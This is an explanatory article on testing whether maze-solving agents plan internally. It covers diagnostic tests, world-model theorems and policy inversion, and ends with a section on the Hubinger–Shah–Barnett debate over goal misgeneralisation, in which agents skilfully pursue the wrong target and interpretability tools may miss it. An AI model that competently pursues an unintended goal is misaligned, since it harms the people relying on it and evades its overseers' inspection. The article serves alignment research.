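An observer who is 50% confident that the model plans internally would become 51% confident after seeing it succeed in larger tree mazes, because the local rule would almost certainly have succeeded too. Seeing it succeed in mazes with loops would raise the observer's confidence to 95%.

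More tree mazes would not help much. Ten passes like the first would multiply the odds by 1.7 and bring the observer's probability to 63%. Even that is too high, because the results are not independent. A local rule that works in one tree maze works in nearly all of them.

The 95% figure holds only if the planner and the local rule are the only possible explanations. Suppose the observer reserves 10% for a heuristic that nobody has described yet, which would pass the loop test 80% of the time, and splits the rest equally between the planner and the local rule. After a pass, the probability of a planner is 80%. The probability of the unknown heuristic rises from 10% to 16%, and further tests with loops would barely distinguish it from the planner.

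### Four strategies in one maze

The following maze has a start at S, one loop and two exits, X and Y. Reaching either exit ends the attempt.

```
A---B---C
|       |
S---D---E---Y
|   |
F   X
```

Suppose the passage from D to X is new, so an agent with stored values learned them when Y was the only exit. The wall follower starts facing D and keeps its left hand on the wall. The planner has an up-to-date map. The table also shows how each strategy behaves after a second change, which adds a wall between S and D.

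| Strategy | With the passage from S to D open | With a wall between S and D |
|---|---|---|
| Wall follower | A, B, C, E, Y (5 moves) | A, B, C, E, Y (5 moves) |
| Dead-end filler | Removes F and keeps everything else | Removes F and keeps everything else |
| Stored values | D, E, Y (3 moves) | Tries D, then has a tie between A and F |
| Planner | D, X (2 moves) | A, B, C, E, Y (5 moves) |

In the first version, all four strategies give different results. The dead-end filler doesn't produce a route, because the loop and both exits remain. The other three reach an exit, so an experimenter who recorded only success would give them the same score.

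In the second version, the wall follower takes the planner's route. An experimenter who used only that version could not tell them apart.

The first version also fails to rule out a simpler rule, which always moves to the neighbouring cell with the shortest straight-line distance to an exit. From S, the cells D and F are equally close to X. If the rule picks D, it reaches X just as the planner does. With the wall in place, it steps into F and then moves back and forth between F and S. The two versions together therefore rule out more than either does alone.

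### Tests that separate the explanations

The same reasoning applies to tests on trained networks. Each of the following separates planning from some alternatives but leaves others open.

| Test | What one would expect of a planner | What would behave differently | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added loops | It takes the shorter branch | Dead-end filling keeps both branches, and a wall follower may circle | A greedy rule with good distance estimates |
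| Newly blocked route | It takes the best detour once it has information about the wall | Stored values first lead to the old route | A network that computes suitable values from the new picture |
| Moved goal | It goes to the new place without retraining | Values or habits tied to the old place | Simple attraction to a visible goal |
| Extra computing time | It improves most where the obvious first move is wrong | A quick fixed rule gains nothing | A local rule that needs more rounds in larger mazes |
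| Altered activations | It follows the edited route | Information that the network does not use has no effect | A network that follows a route without having compared it with others |

In the moved-goal test, an agent that still goes to the old place may be searching well for the wrong target, so failure is weak evidence about whether it plans. The blocked-route test avoids this problem if the experimenter keeps the goal in the same place.

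The first three tests require only control over the maze. The fourth, extra computing time, requires the ability to run the network for longer, and the fifth, altered activations, requires access to its internals. The Sokoban-playing DRC agent has the strongest record on these last two tests, because extra time improved its play and editing its routes changed its moves. But the evidence that its routes compete came from examining the connections between channels, not from either test.

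### World models in a capable agent's policy

A mathematical result seems to allow a more direct inference from success to internal structure. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that can achieve enough different goals in an environment must have learned how that environment works. The term "world model" remains loosely defined, as Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. Richens and colleagues use it for an estimate of the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. In a maze, that amounts to a map of where every move leads.

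Their theorem requires the following:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent observes the state completely, receives a goal as input and does not choose at random.
- Goals can be sequences, such as "go to C, then return to A, then go to J", and can offer alternatives joined by "or". The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the *depth*.
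- For every goal up to depth n, the agent does almost as well as the best possible agent.

The last requirement is a *regret condition*. With δ as the permitted failure rate, the condition and the resulting guarantee are:

```
P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible agent succeeds)

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

P    true probability that an action leads to a certain next state
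P̂    estimate recovered from the agent's policy
```

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 when the agent can handle goals of depth 51, and at most 0.0105 at depth 5,001. An agent with a high failure rate can also have an accurate world model by this measure if it meets the condition for very long goals.

The proof recovers the probabilities by offering the agent choices. Suppose that in a slippery maze, a move from A to B works 80% of the time. The agent's goal is to attempt the move ten times and have either at most r attempts succeed or more than r succeed. Each alternative requires a different first action, so the first action shows which one the agent is pursuing. When r is 7, the first alternative has a 32% chance, so the best agent chooses the second. When r is 8, the first has a 62% chance, so the best agent switches to it. An observer who sees the switch at 8 can infer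 that the move works about 80% of the time.

With n attempts, this method can estimate a probability only to within about 1/n. This is precise enough in an ordinary maze, where every move either works or doesn't, because the outsider can round the estimate to 0 or 1.

The theorem does not apply to *myopic* agents, which can only handle goals they must reach with their next move. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It would choose the same action whether the probabilities were 90% and 10% or 51% and 49%, so its policy does not reveal them.

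Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that a suboptimal agent that considers only its current state cannot meet the regret condition at every depth. For any δ below 1, the agent will violate the condition on some long enough goal. For example, suppose an agent is 99% as reliable as the best possible one at crossing a passage where a single failure is final. On a goal that requires 500 crossings, it is less than 1% as likely to succeed as the best possible agent.

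Lu and colleagues therefore check one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend on a single passage, the probability for that passage can be estimated from its policy, whatever the agent does elsewhere. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 51, the error is at most about 0.04. The check needs the true probability as an input, so it can confirm that an agent's behaviour fits that probability but can't be used to map an unknown maze.

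In practice, the original method tolerates some failure. Richens and colleagues tried it on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely on some goals, but the probabilities it recovered were still accurate on average. They became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### Recovering a map from an agent that only looks up values

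Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, make the difference very clear, because they recover world models from the stored action values of model-free agents. The ten-cell maze shows how this is possible:

```
A---B---C   D---E
|           |
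F---G---H---I---J
```

Suppose the goal is J and γ = 0.9. H and D are both two steps from J, so at I the moves to H and D both have a value of 0.81. You can't tell from these values which cell each move leads to. Suppose the agent also has values for a second goal at A. H is three steps from A and D is five, so for this goal the moves to H and D have values of 0.73 and 0.59.

Every cell in this maze has a different pair of distances to J and A. An outsider who has the values for both goals can therefore work out where each move leads and draw the complete map. The agent only looks up the values for its current goal and makes the move with the highest one.

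Letcher and colleagues automate the outsider's work with *P-learning*, a procedure that adjusts a model of the environment until it fits the agent's values, the reverse of Q-learning. They tested it on FourRooms, a grid of four connected rooms. One goal was enough for a nearly perfect model when each move had a predictable result, four were enough with wind, and 20 with random teleporting. A single goal can be enough because small random differences in reward break ties like the one between H and D.

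Another of their agents had learned to move a simulated robot arm to four positions. They recovered an accurate model of the arm from the agent's values, then trained a new policy to reach a certain speed. This policy trained entirely inside the recovered model and was close to optimal. The original agent had trained only on positions, so its values contained information about the arm that its own way of choosing actions did not use.

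A recoverable map is therefore compatible with planning, table lookup and anything in between. Failure to recover a map would not rule out planning either because, as Richens and colleagues point out, an agent with a good world model could still break the regret condition by making mistakes when planning with it.

### Each maze as a new environment

The theorem concerns many goals in one environment, whereas a typical maze experiment tests one goal, reaching the exit, in many environments.

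An agent with a full view receives the maze layout as input, so applying the theorem to each maze separately and recovering the layout from the agent's policy would show only that the agent used its input. The theorem also doesn't apply to most maze solvers. DT-Net can connect any two marked points but cannot take an instruction such as "visit C before J", and the cheese-seeking mouse takes no instructions.

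One could also treat all mazes as a single environment, where each state is a layout and a position. Moves never lead from one layout to another, which violates the requirement that the agent can reach any state from any other. Starting a random new maze after each exit would fix this. But even tree mazes on a five-by-five grid would give about 14 billion states, and the agent would have to meet the regret condition for goals involving any of them.

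In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that does well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. They assume that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, as in image classification, so the theorem does not apply to a maze, where every move changes the agent's position. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

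Even a version that covers mazes would require success under a wide range of known changes. A high score on mazes from one generator is much weaker evidence, because the generator may never produce the changes that would expose a shortcut.

A further problem is that first-person agents do not observe the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to such agents, and to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. Surprisingly, the result holds even if all positions look identical and the agent can never tell where it is.

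The explanation is that the goals refer to true positions, which the agent may reach without noticing. Under the best strategy in the proof, the agent makes one informed choice at the start and then wanders at random, because there is no penalty for taking long. It has to know which outcome is more likely, but it does not have to find its way anywhere. Cifuentes notes that the result can fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and that it might also fail if there is a penalty for time. Maze agents usually have a time limit or lose reward with every step, so we can learn little from the extension about how they navigate.

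### Whether a wrong goal requires search

When Evan Hubinger proposed the green-arrow maze in 2019, he and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed about a related inference. Hubinger argued that an agent can carry its skill but not its goal into new mazes only if it performs some kind of internal search, because otherwise it would have no objective that could fail to generalise. On this view, an agent that navigates skilfully to the arrow must be searching.

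Shah disagreed, arguing that networks can learn heuristics that do not look like search and still work well in new conditions. One can describe such an agent as having a goal, and predict its behaviour that way, without finding a goal inside it. Shah also expected skill to carry over if only the arrow moved, but to break down if the maze became larger. The later experiments with moved cheese fit the first prediction.

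Matthew Barnett supported Shah's side with an example in *Malign generalization without internal search*. A simulated spacecraft learns to land on pads that are always red. It could do this by learning a short list of rules, such as which thruster to fire when red ground lies to the left. If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, these rules steer the craft competently into the crater, even though it never generates or compares plans.

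Hubinger replied that small examples like this are possible, but that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk seem to need optimisation. Hubinger was "pretty uncertain" about this. Barnett answered that a list of rules can call on very powerful subroutines, including ones that search, while the error lies in the rule that decides which subroutine to use. Hubinger regarded such an agent as an optimiser whose objective depends on the situation.

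DT-Net is evidence against Hubinger's original claim. It generalises to much larger mazes, but in mazes with loops it removes dead ends instead of drawing the shortest path. It is a counterexample if removing dead ends counts as a goal but not as search, and both points are debatable. The weaker claim about serious risks is harder to test with mazes, because a method that works well enough in mazes may be useless for more varied problems.

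The disagreement matters for how researchers inspect networks. Barnett argued that tools built to find an explicit objective and a search that serves it would fail on an agent made of rules. Hubinger thought a fixed list of rules would be fairly easy to interpret and worried more about agents whose own optimisation changes their objective.

The blocked-route test could provide some evidence of whether a maze agent with the wrong goal is searching. The experimenter would close the usual way to the corner and leave a longer one open. An agent that takes the best detour to the corner on its first attempt is more likely to be searching than one that runs into the new wall, although a good enough heuristic could also find the detour.
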